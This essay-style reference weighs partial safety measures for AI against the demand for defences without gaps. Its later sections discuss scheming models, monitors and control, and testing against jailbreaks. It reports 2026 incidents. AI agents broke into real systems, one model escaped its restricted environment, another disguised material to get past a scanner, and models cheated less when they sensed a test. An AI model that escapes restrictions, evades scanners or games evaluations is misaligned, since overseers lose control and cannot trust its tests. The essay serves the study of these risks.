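Hiding how a defence works imposes this kind of cost on an attacker, and people who think in terms of cost regard it more favourably than those who want a defence without gaps. It can take the defender almost no effort. Cook (2024), in *security by obscurity*, gives the example of a public encryption key, which people can use to send its owner secret messages and which is safe to show to anyone. Cook publishes one for strangers, but would give a key meant for work messages only to the people who need it. The gain in security may be small,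 but Cook is confident that nothing is lost.

Obscurity also delays attackers. A reader of the essay from CERIAS described websites whose pages end with a line naming the software they run and its version. Attackers use programs that search for this line to find out which attack to use. Deleting it takes a minute and hides the site from those programs, though not from somebody who studies that site. Another reader scrambled the names in program code to make it harder to understand, hoping to delay opponents long enough to change the code again. According to the essay, nearly all software already depends on obscurity, since it contains flaws that no attacker has found.

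The essay counts the time an attacker spends working out a design as part of the work factor. Under the stricter definition, the attacker knows the design from the start, so hiding it adds nothing to the work factor.

Obscurity is perhaps most useful for catching intruders. A burglar who doesn't know where the silver is has to open several cupboards, and one of them may have an alarm. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a proposal to build apparent flaws into a system and watch for anybody who tries to use them. This defence needs secrecy, because attackers who knew which flaws were false would avoid them. But if the secret gets out, the defenders can plant new flaws, just as they could change a lock after losing the key.

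Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, reply that secrecy keeps defenders ignorant too. The short paper was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, and it expired without becoming a standard. In their view, hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Attackers gain status by sharing what they find, so their knowledge spreads quickly. When security professionals keep quiet, other defenders can't look for a solution. Their example is a weakness in the system that turns website names into network addresses. Attackers knew of it long before most defenders did, which probably delayed a cryptographic protection.

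The history of anonymised data supports this view. Hall and colleagues recount that companies including AOL and Netflix published data about their users after trying to hide users' identities, and researchers still identified some of them. Organisations became more careful because the researchers published their attacks. Other researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about how much a data set reveals. Hall and colleagues also note a problem that has no good parallel in ordinary security. Many AI systems are designed to achieve a measured score, and publishing the measure can make it easier to game, so openness can damage what outsiders want to inspect.

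The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Bellovin and Bush accept that whoever finds a flaw should first give the manufacturer a short private warning, with time to test a repair. The CERIAS essay says that owners can't expect to keep a known flaw secret indefinitely. Secrecy does little harm if competent outsiders have already examined a defence, but a lot if it prevents them from doing so. A developer could, for example, let outside researchers study a filter in full without telling the public the exact score at which it blocks an answer.

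### Against reasoning only about the limit

Somebody who wants a defence without gaps can accept all of this and still say that a superintelligence could overcome any difficulty put in its way. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 essay series, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside criticise this as asymptotic reasoning, in which people imagine one quantity, such as the attacker's capability, growing without limit and reject any research that looks useless in that limit. They think this excludes valuable work and favours problems on which nobody can make progress.

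Hendrycks and Woodside argue that defenders improve too. Suppose that after $t$ years an attacking AI has capability $t$ and a defending AI has capability $2t$. Both grow without limit, but the defender is always twice as capable. If the rates were swapped, the attacker would always be twice as capable. So knowing that future attackers will be extremely capable doesn't tell us who wins, and research that makes defences improve faster can change the outcome. Hendrycks and Woodside see no decisive reason to expect attack to be far ahead of defence. For example, large companies sometimes behave badly in pursuit of profit, but in many countries they don't hire hitmen to kill their competitors' directors, because the government watches for the worst things they might do.

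Proponents of this view apply the same idea to the nearest unblocked strategy, a bad plan that resembles a banned one but falls just outside the ban. Tax law suffers badly from such loopholes because it consists of precise rules. Murderers rarely escape through a loophole in the definition of homicide, because a judge and jury can recognise a killing that no lawmaker foresaw. Neural networks can also learn vague standards such as "reasonable", so an AI could judge another AI's plans without a list of forbidden ones. This works only if the AI being judged isn't too much cleverer than the judge.

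They also object that researchers who study only superintelligence can run few experiments and get little sign of whether they are making progress, because nobody knows what a superintelligence will look like. Testing takes time even in mathematics, where Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for years before somebody found the flaw. If a crisis makes governments want safety measures quickly, they will need ones that people have already tried.

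Hendrycks and Woodside prefer to judge a measure by whether it improves the current situation. They consider going from 99.9% safe to 99.99% safe highly valuable. If those are the yearly chances of avoiding a catastrophe, the expected time until one rises from 1,000 years to 10,000. They recommend combining many measures to raise the attacker's cost, and point out that this cost has to be large enough but need not be infinite.

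The percentages are less impressive if an attacker can search for the failures. At a cent an attempt, the same improvement raises the expected cost to an attacker who tries at random from about \$10 to \$100. The comparison between attack and defence is the better argument, but it only shows that defenders might keep up. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves don't expect anyone to restrain a system far more intelligent than all others, and want to prevent any system from getting that far ahead. They also worry that defending AIs might collude with the AI they are supposed to restrain. They accept that imagining an all-powerful superintelligence can be a useful exercise, so long as some researchers do other work.

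### A higher climb before the first fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that a measure that makes attacks slightly harder can make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will soon fall and break a few bones, but with it she will climb higher and the fall may kill her. They think it would be wrong to hand her the chalk, and that the same reasoning applies to safety measures for AI.

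The argument has four premises:

1. *Certain Failure.* A safety failure will happen.
2. *Getting Worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we add safety measures than if we don't.
4. *Common Decency.* We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

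It follows that we shouldn't add these safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt ordinary precautions such as door locks, because locking a door doesn't help make burglars more powerful. But if a filter on a language model keeps out would-be poisoners for three years, the first one to get past it will have the help of a model with three more years of development.

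Few people will reject the last premise. Comparison is also hard to avoid if AI becomes more powerful every year, since anything that prevents early failures means the first one happens later, when AI is more powerful. The argument depends mostly on the other two premises.

A small calculation shows how much depends on Certain Failure. Suppose AI gains one unit of power a year, and the first failure does harm equal to AI's power at the time. Suppose also that the yearly chance of failure is 20% without a safety measure and 10% with it. The table shows the expected harm from the first failure if the danger ends after a given time, perhaps because researchers have solved the problem or governments have stopped the work.

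| Danger ends after | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 15 years | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Never | 5.0 | 10.0 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and the measure doubles the expected harm. If the danger ends within ten years, the measure reduces the expected harm because it raises the chance of getting through without any failure. A partial measure is therefore worth much more to people who have a plan for the extra time it gives them.

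Failure isn't certain if the yearly risk falls fast enough. A risk that starts at 10% and halves every year adds up to less than 20% over all future years. But if the harm a failure would do doubles every year, the expected harm in each year stays the same. Cappelen and colleagues therefore argue that safety must improve faster than danger grows. They doubt that it can, because safety depends on fallible people and physical switches and demands precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Even if safety and danger stay level on average, a brief period when danger is ahead could be disastrous.

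When the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues appeared on an online forum, one reader asked whether it assumed its conclusion. Another objected that the main safety measure its opponents want is a pause. This is a good objection to a sweeping reading of the argument, because a pause stops AI development from going further, but Cappelen and colleagues claim only that "certain" safety measures increase the risk. A third reader, who works on alignment methods, accepted the criticism but noted that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method.

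Getting Worse fails when a measure limits damage as well as delaying it. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because although they help the climber go higher, they also give her something to grab as she falls. By the same reasoning, a developer could more easily defend a rule that limits what an AI can reach than one that only makes its failures rarer.

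The premise can also fail when more disasters follow the first. In another of their examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it raises the toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should save it. They answer that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. On numbers alone, that would justify letting the village die if its destruction gave the town more than a 1 in 15 chance of escaping.

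That answer relies on people learning from disasters, as does one reply to the whole argument. If failures are small and visible, developers can study them and make the next system safer. Cappelen and colleagues respond that what is true of one climb is true of every climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up. The first response is weak, because a climber who has learned from a fall doesn't face the same odds next time. The second depends on how fast people learn. Developers can also learn from incidents that the argument doesn't count as failures, such as those in 2026 when AI agents got out of their test environments but didn't kill 10,000 people.

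Cappelen and Hawthorne later developed the argument with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*. Their advice on partial measures depends on which route to survival looks most likely. They suggest that people should use accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful AI if a ban is humanity's best hope, but try very hard to prevent accidents if the best hope is reliable oversight.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, while a very large one might come too late. Preventing small accidents, however, can teach people how to prevent large ones. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It,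 Everyone Dies*, is pessimistic about learning from accidents at all, because a superintelligence would give no warning and a disaster caused by a weaker AI might lead people to guard against the wrong thing.

A safeguard that records the attacks it stops lets developers prevent a disaster and still learn from the attempt. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. They considered this approach difficult on computers, where a clever intruder can erase the traces. Where it does work, developers can study a blocked attack while the model is still at its present level of power. If the filter doesn't report the attack, they learn about it only when an attacker gets through, and by then the model may be much more powerful.

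## The view that the worst case is often the wrong assumption

How hard an attack is matters only if somebody or something is attacking. A developer who wonders whether a new model will turn out dangerous doesn't face an adversary the way a shopkeeper guarding a safe does, because training may produce a dangerous model but isn't aimed at producing one. Some researchers think that people in AI safety assume an adversary too readily, and so dismiss measures that would make a disaster much less likely.

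### Separate reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished several reasons for assuming that whatever can go wrong will. He said he had confused two of them until the day before he wrote it.

One reason to assume the worst case is that something is searching for your mistakes. If ten clever people check the plans of an AI that wants to harm them, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, even if only a tiny fraction of possible plans are disastrous. In this case, Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky that designers need a strong argument that their system is infallible. A sceptic would have to show that nothing is searching for bad plans, or that such plans are too hard to find.

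Another reason for pessimism is that most possible outcomes may be bad. Evan Hubinger and others have argued that training can produce a deceptive model in more ways than it can produce a reliably well-behaved one. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 90 black balls and 10 white ones will probably get a black one, even though the draw is random. With 50 of each, the chance would be even. This reason therefore justifies only as much pessimism as the share of bad outcomes does, and people who disagree should argue about that share.

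People also assume the worst because they want a general solution. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. Usually nobody is listening, but a method that works against such an eavesdropper also works in milder cases. If no such method exists, people learn that they have to stop the eavesdropper from reading the messages. For a similar reason, Christiano counts a failure story against a training method however unlikely its events are. Wanting a general solution is a good reason to research the worst case, but it doesn't show that the worst case is likely, or that a developer should reject a filter because it would fail in that case.

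People deciding where to work can also have reason to focus on bad cases. On the logistic curve, progress raises the chance of success most when the odds are about even, so someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10% should prepare for a harder problem than they expect, while someone who puts it at 90% should prepare for an easier one. This reasoning leaves out what other people are working on, and a neglected problem may deserve attention even if the odds there are worse.

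A plan may have to withstand many unlikely failures. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons the data. He thought this unlikely, but guessed that there were 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each of 100 independent scenarios had a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. Preventing half of them would reduce it to about 22%. Partial work helps here because preventing some scenarios doesn't make the others more likely.

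Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that people should ask separately whether things will go badly and which cases to work on. Someone can reasonably spend years on defences against a hostile superintelligence while thinking one will probably never exist.

### A hostile model and the process that produces it

Shlegeris had confused two reasons for assuming the worst case. One is that an adversary is searching for mistakes, and the other is that the outcomes are mostly bad. Both come up when a developer trains a powerful AI. If the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend, it may try to get through training and do harm later. It can use any strategy that works, so Shlegeris thinks that blocking only some of its strategies achieves little. The training process, however, is not an adversary. Models that would pass every test and then turn on their developers may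 be possible, but the risk depends on how often training produces one, since a model that nobody trains can't do anything.

A simple formula shows the difference. Let $q$ be the chance that training produces a hostile model, $k$ the number of gaps left in the safeguards, and $s$ the chance that a hostile model finds any particular gap. If it finds each gap independently and needs only one, then

$$\text{risk} = q\,\bigl[1-(1-s)^k\bigr].$$

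The table starts with a 20% chance of a hostile model and ten gaps.

| Situation | Risk if the model finds 10% of gaps | Risk if it finds 90% of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gaps | 13% | 20% |
| Five gaps | 8% | 20% |
| One gap | 2% | 18% |
| Ten gaps, hostile models half as likely | 6.5% | 10% |

Closing nine of the ten gaps hardly helps against the more capable model, while making hostile models half as likely halves the risk. If the model is the less capable one, closing nine gaps is the better choice. Shlegeris's contrast therefore depends on how good the model is at finding gaps, as well as on whether it is hostile.

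*Extreme Security*, a 2022 essay, argues that discussions of alignment often ignore the training process. When someone proposes having two AIs debate each other, a critic replies that they might learn to conspire. When someone proposes using weaker AIs for safety research, a critic replies that one of them might be hiding its full ability. In both cases, the critic imagines a mind that an "Evil Supervillain" designed to pass the proposed check. The essay asks critics to explain why a realistic training process would produce such a mind. It also concedes that arguments about what training will produce are fragile, and that nobody wants to rely on them when the world is at stake.

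A commenter on *Extreme Security* gave a good answer that doesn't assume an adversary. Developers reject models that fail their checks, which leaves the good models and any bad ones that happen to pass every check. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is good, good models always pass, and the checks catch 99% of bad ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 good ones and 999 bad ones pass, so 91% of those that pass are bad. If half of all models were good, only about 1% of those that pass the same checks would be bad.

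Better checks also help by different amounts in the two cases. If they let through half as many bad models, the share of bad ones among those that pass falls from 91% to 83% in the first case, and from about 1% to 0.5% in the second. The risk depends on the share of bad models among those people use, so halving the number that pass a check halves the risk only if good models are fairly common.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the claim that bad models must be likely because there are more kinds of them. They apply the same reasoning to a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples perfectly has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get most other sums wrong. By that reasoning, the network shouldn't learn to add, but in practice such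 networks get new sums right. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced networks that did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training in the same setting reached 98.5% on new examples, even though many bad networks were close to the one it found.

These results show that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training will produce. They are weaker evidence that training won't produce a schemer, a model that behaves well so that it can gain power later. A schemer would also do well on new test examples, so a high test score can't distinguish it from a model with good aims. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope criticise, prefers a looser argument that there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody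 gives a reason to dismiss it. Belrose and Pope reply that people once had the same vague worry about networks that only memorise their training examples.

### Avoiding a powerful adversary

Rohin Shah suggested that if hostile models are the main danger, developers can try never to create one. He was responding in the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, where Ben Pace had argued that partial transparency might only move hostile activity out of sight. Shah accepted that people facing a powerful adversary need security, but listed several ways they might avoid facing one. They might agree not to build very powerful AI. AI might also make people more capable, so that no system gets far ahead of them. Or developers might align a system slightly more intelligent than people, use it to design its successor, and repeat the process.

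Shah still thought that such plans needed something like security thinking. Suppose developers use a detector to catch hostile planning before it develops. If no hostile planner exists yet, nothing is trying to fool the detector, so any miss would be an accident. But a miss could let a hostile model develop that is very hard to correct, so the detector still needs a very low failure rate.

A low rate of accidental failure is easier to demonstrate than safety in the worst case. If a detector catches all of 3,000 randomly chosen cases, testers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. But they would need realistic examples of early hostile planning, which they might not have. The calculation also stops applying if developers train a model against the detector, because the detector's misses are then no longer accidental.

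Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating a powerful adversary, but doesn't think it's easy. Developers might accidentally build a system far more capable than they intended. If it searched hard enough for unusual solutions, it could find a dangerous one without any wish to defeat them. Bensinger said security thinking is meant mostly to stop an adversary from appearing, though it is also a precaution in case one does.

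Shah agreed that a design should ideally survive such a surprise, but expected this to take much more time and effort, which developers might not have. He hoped that early systems would fail in unexpected ways without causing a catastrophe, so that people would learn what to look for. He said he was assuming gradual progress and would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump in capability. He and Bensinger wanted the same outcome but disagreed about how easily an accident could prevent it.

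### The case against the security analogy

Pope criticised the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He pointed out that small changes can ruin a cryptographic system. Before hashing a password, for example, a computer usually adds a random string called a salt, so that a thief can't use one ready-made table of hashes against every user. If a programmer adds the salt after hashing, it becomes almost useless.

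Neural networks tolerate much rougher treatment than rockets do. Researchers can swap two neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can train copies of a model on different tasks and add up the changes to get one model that is good at several. They can also join parts of different models without retraining them. Developers often double a model's size without changing anything else, and it works fine, whereas a rocket would probably explode if engineers doubled only its fuel tanks. Pope concludes that machine learning is a strange field of its own, and that intuitions from security or rocketry are likely to mislead people about it.

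The examples show that networks tolerate changes not designed to break them. Someone trying to make a network fail can still succeed, as Uesato and colleagues did with image classifiers. Asking how something could fail is also useful even for systems that don't break easily.

Pope's argument about training is stronger. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't become less reliable with use. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution. Whether it is depends partly on how often developers use it. If 100 training runs each had an independent 1% chance of producing a hostile model, the chance of getting at least one would be about 63%.

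Pope also argues that an AI can have good values even if it can be corrupted. Extreme pain or hunger could make any person act badly, but decent people try to stay out of such situations. He thinks it is far easier to build an AI that avoids harmful influences than one that can withstand all of them. He noted that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaking itself.

Other people did try to jailbreak it, and often succeeded. Pope grants this, and it limits his argument. Some users will search for inputs that make a model misbehave, so developers need defences against them even if training gives every model good values. Pope also grants that a bad enough failure of training would create a hostile AI, though he thinks this is much easier to avoid than Yudkowsky does.

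Later in 2023, Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their essay "AI is easy to control". They argued in part that developers can see everything inside an AI. Nate Soares, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, replied that this was a reason for hope, but that slow progress in interpreting a network's numbers undermined that hope. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, was much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose.

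### Whether current models act against their developers

In several incidents in 2026, models got past restrictions, apparently to finish their tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them a connection. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue.

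In the most worrying case, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, this model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models misbehaved in such tests about 30% of the time. Because the recreation was a simulation, Anthropic was cautious about applying these figures to real situations.

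One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the worst incident. It checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and based on that reasoning it classified the incident as one with nothing real at stake. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to deceive anyone watching, so a model can evidently get past a safeguard without being hostile to the people who built it.

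OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work for long periods, that did search for gaps. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but in one test this model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so that it could publish its results. In another case, a scanner blocked it, so it disguised the material to get through and openly told the user why. OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows the whole course of its work, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

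A model that does this exerts optimization pressure on its restrictions, whatever it is trying to achieve. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in Common Dreams (2026), thinks they did it because that was the easiest way to do well on a test, but he also said, "The AI itself was the attacker." There are also signs of coordination outside Anthropic's four cases, since the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that OpenAI agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other as early as May.

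Incidents like these can't rule out a hidden adversary, because a capable one might avoid causing any. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and on how the current ones were trained. If that judgement is wrong, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It thinks they are "likely" to prevent it when the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. The company's safety case therefore depends heavily on hostile models being rare, and Shlegeris says their frequency is the quantity that matters for a training process.

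Anthropic's overall assessment has become somewhat less reassuring. In a pilot report on a 2025 model, it called the risk of serious sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from Anthropic's newest model remained "low".

Tests of behaviour are also becoming harder to interpret. An automated review of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect in a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable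 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the previous version, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice called the results very tentative. The model may have been hiding its usual behaviour, or it may have taken the extra sentence as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Either way, it would look more honest under test than it is in ordinary use, so an audit can mislead developers even if the model has no plan to harm them.

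### Progress against one kind of search

The restricted environment that OpenAI's model escaped had been good enough for earlier models, which stopped when they met an obstacle. The later model was more persistent and escaped in an hour, though it too was working on a task that people had given it. Closing the gap it used would be real progress against models that can't find another, but it might delay a model that can find nearly any gap by only another hour.

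A better training method could make hostile models much rarer but do nothing to stop a user who steals a password or tricks a non-hostile model into helping with a crime. A filter might stop most of those users without changing how often training produces a hostile model. Against a hostile model, the filter would matter only for harm that has to pass through it. People can therefore agree on how well a measure works but disagree about whether it is progress, because they expect danger from different sources.

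## Five tests for a partial measure

Suppose a developer announces a new filter. Someone who fears a superintelligent adversary will ask what other routes of attack remain, while someone who fears a few amateur poisoners will ask how soon an amateur would give up. They may never agree about which danger is greater, but both can find out the answers to both questions. The table lists five such questions. The list is this reference's own synthesis of the views described so far, and nobody who holds those views has proposed it as a set.

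| Test | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | How much protection remains once attackers know the design? | Kerckhoffs's principle |
| Effort | As an attacker spends more, does success quickly become almost certain? | The view that raising the attacker's cost is progress |
| Removal | Does the measure take away what the attacker needs, or only hide or displace it? | The view that only a defence without gaps counts |
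| Selection | Does the measure still work after developers have trained or chosen models to pass it? | The dispute over whether training is an adversary |
| Repair | Do people see and fix failures before they cause irreversible harm? | The hope of learning from early failures, which Rohin Shah and some who think in terms of cost share |

A measure can be worth having without passing all five tests. Passing Removal matters most against a model that can find nearly any gap, while passing Effort and Repair may be enough against people with little money or patience.

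### Disclosure

The simplest way to measure disclosure is to give two groups of testers the same time and tools, and to give only one group the design. If attacks succeed with probability $a$ without the design and $b$ with it, the share of the protection that remains is

$$\frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

For MELON, the defence with a hidden test prompt, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates of 76% without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it, so about a fifth of its protection remained. The informed group should get all available information about the defence. In *Security in the Real World* (1999), Schneier describes working from a product's source code and design documents, because testers who receive only the finished product spend much of their time working out how it works.

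Many papers, including *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compare a fixed list of attacks with adaptive ones instead. The gap between the two success rates depends on both what attackers know and how hard they search, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from secrecy. Attackers can also learn about a design they haven't been shown. The attacking language model in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) does this from the system's replies alone.

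A cipher that has survived public attack passes this test. The American standards agency NIST received 15 entries in an open contest for a new cipher, and Schneier reported that cryptographers had broken four of them by June 1999. The designs were public from the start, so secrecy did not protect the ones that survived.

Ciphers that companies invent and keep secret usually fail. In *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* (1998), Schneier wrote that it takes a couple of days to reconstruct such a cipher from the program that uses it. His firm had broken many published ciphers and had an even better record against secret ones. Anyone can design a cipher that they can't break themselves, and a company that keeps its design secret may never learn that other people can break it.

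The test underrates some secret measures. Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, contrasts a pit covered with leaves with a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall can tell others to walk round it. The camera can record a hundred trespassers without any of them noticing. Testers who knew where the camera was would easily avoid it and give it a low score, although real intruders might not find it for years.

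A low score also doesn't settle whether to publish a design. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who each choose a system to examine. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, and malicious ones exploit or sell them. If several hackers examine the same system, hacker $i$, with skill $s_i$, finds the flaw first with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)},$$

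where $w$ rises with skill. An open system costs nothing to examine and a closed one costs something. Say that a flaw is worth \$5,000 to an honest researcher and \$50,000 to a criminal, and that taking the closed system apart costs \$10,000. The researcher would lose money even if certain to find the flaw, while the criminal comes out ahead with any chance above 20%. So the closed system attracts mostly criminals. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, honest ones are more likely to be first to a flaw in any open system than in any closed one.

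The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems for free, and it doesn't directly apply if everyone faces a small cost. Publishing flaws may also do harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of real attacks, found that they spread faster and reached more targets when a flaw had been published in full than when disclosure was limited. An open design still allows the short private warning that Bellovin and Bush accept before anyone publishes a flaw.

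### Effort

A model that gives in to a harmful request at once and a model that refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth both have a 100% attack success rate after ten tries. To tell them apart, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plot success against the computing an attacker uses. For each number of tries $\lambda$, they calculate the share of attacks that have succeeded by then, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$, and the average computing spent on each, $\bar{C}(\lambda)$. They then report the computing at which half the attacks succeed:

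$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}.$$

If fewer than half succeed, they set the number to infinity. That sounds better than it is, since the attackers had only ten tries.

Each figure also applies to only one method of attack, and a sensible attacker would use the one that needs the least computation. One of the models took about 400 trillion arithmetic operations to reach 50% with the most laborious of three methods, but 23 trillion with the simplest. Its score on this test should be 23 trillion.

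Measuring cost in computing leaves out human labour, which may be most of it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) count hours instead. They describe how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. The developer pays a red team, people who try to break the safeguards, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then plots the number of requests each member fulfils against the time they spend.

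The developer then estimates whether real attackers would spend that long. Suppose an attacker would need 60 days with an unrestricted model to reach a given chance of success, and searching for gaps in the safeguards adds 90 days, for a total of 150. If only half of those who would persist for 60 days would persist for 150, the safeguards halve the number who get that far.

Encryption passes easily, because a longer key adds little work for its user and a great deal for an attacker, as Schneier notes in *The Doghouse*. With a 128-bit key, an attacker who tests a trillion keys a second for a year has less than one chance in $10^{19}$ of finding it. With a million times the budget, the chance is still below one in ten trillion. A bicycle lock with three dials fails because it has only 1,000 combinations, and a thief who tries one every two seconds will open it within 34 minutes.

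A test can overstate the effort an attack takes if testers start from nothing while real attackers reuse a jailbreak someone else found. *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System* (Coffee, 1998) reports Schneier's comparison of such attackers to a 15-year-old who can fire a pistol without knowing any ballistics. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would.

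### The fence post and coverage

Testers can also measure how hard one route is when attackers can take another. Schneier wrote in 1998 that most door locks have four pins with ten positions each, which makes 10,000 possible keys. A lock with ten pins would have 10 billion possible keys, but it probably wouldn't make the house safer, because burglars smash windows and kick in doors. He compared a defender who thinks only about ciphers to a householder who, instead of building a fence, puts "an immense stake into the ground" and hopes that the intruder runs into it.

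That summer he told Coffee that he would rather have a palisade 20 feet tall along the whole side of a fortress than a spike one mile tall in front of the gate. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, once showed a picture of a cosy house whose fence was a single picket a mile high, as Denker (2005) recalled in a message to a cryptography mailing list. Both images illustrate the mistake of continuing to strengthen one part of a defence because everybody is looking at it.

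Coverage is the extent to which a defence stands across all the routes an attacker could take. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the costs of getting in by each route, an attacker who knows them pays

$$C = \min(c_1, \dots, c_n).$$

Suppose breaking into a house costs a burglar \$500 in time and tools through the door, \$200 through the wall and \$20 through the window. The burglar will choose the window. A lock that raises the cost of the door to \$1 million leaves the cheapest break-in at \$20, while ordinary bars on the window raise it to \$200, the cost of going through the wall. The lock would look better in a test where intruders picked a route at random, since it would stop about a third of them.

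Denker proposed calling such a defence a "one-picket fence" but thought the name too kind, because a single picket may be a small part of a real solution. The calculation supports his point. Once the owner has secured the window and the wall, the strength of the door determines how hard it is for a burglar to get in. Until then, a better lock is valuable only to the extent that somebody is likely to secure the window and the wall too.

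Encryption can fully block one route of attack, the interception of messages. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes the case of an eavesdropper who reads every message sent. A cipher that works even then defeats a tap on any cable, so the defender doesn't need to know where the taps might be. Other routes stay open, and Schneier notes that even if the email encryption program PGP were perfect, somebody could install software that records what its user types. But that attacker has to get into each computer separately, whereas one tap on a major cable could have exposed the messages of millions of people.

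### Removal

Testers who count failures only at the protected spot will miss displacement. In Ben Pace's prison example, the staff would see the digging stop in office block 17 and might conclude that they had solved the problem. Comparing total failures across every route before and after the measure shows how much it has helped. If thefts of protected cars fall by 80 and thefts of other cars rise by 40, total thefts have fallen by only 40 because the other 40 have moved to other cars.

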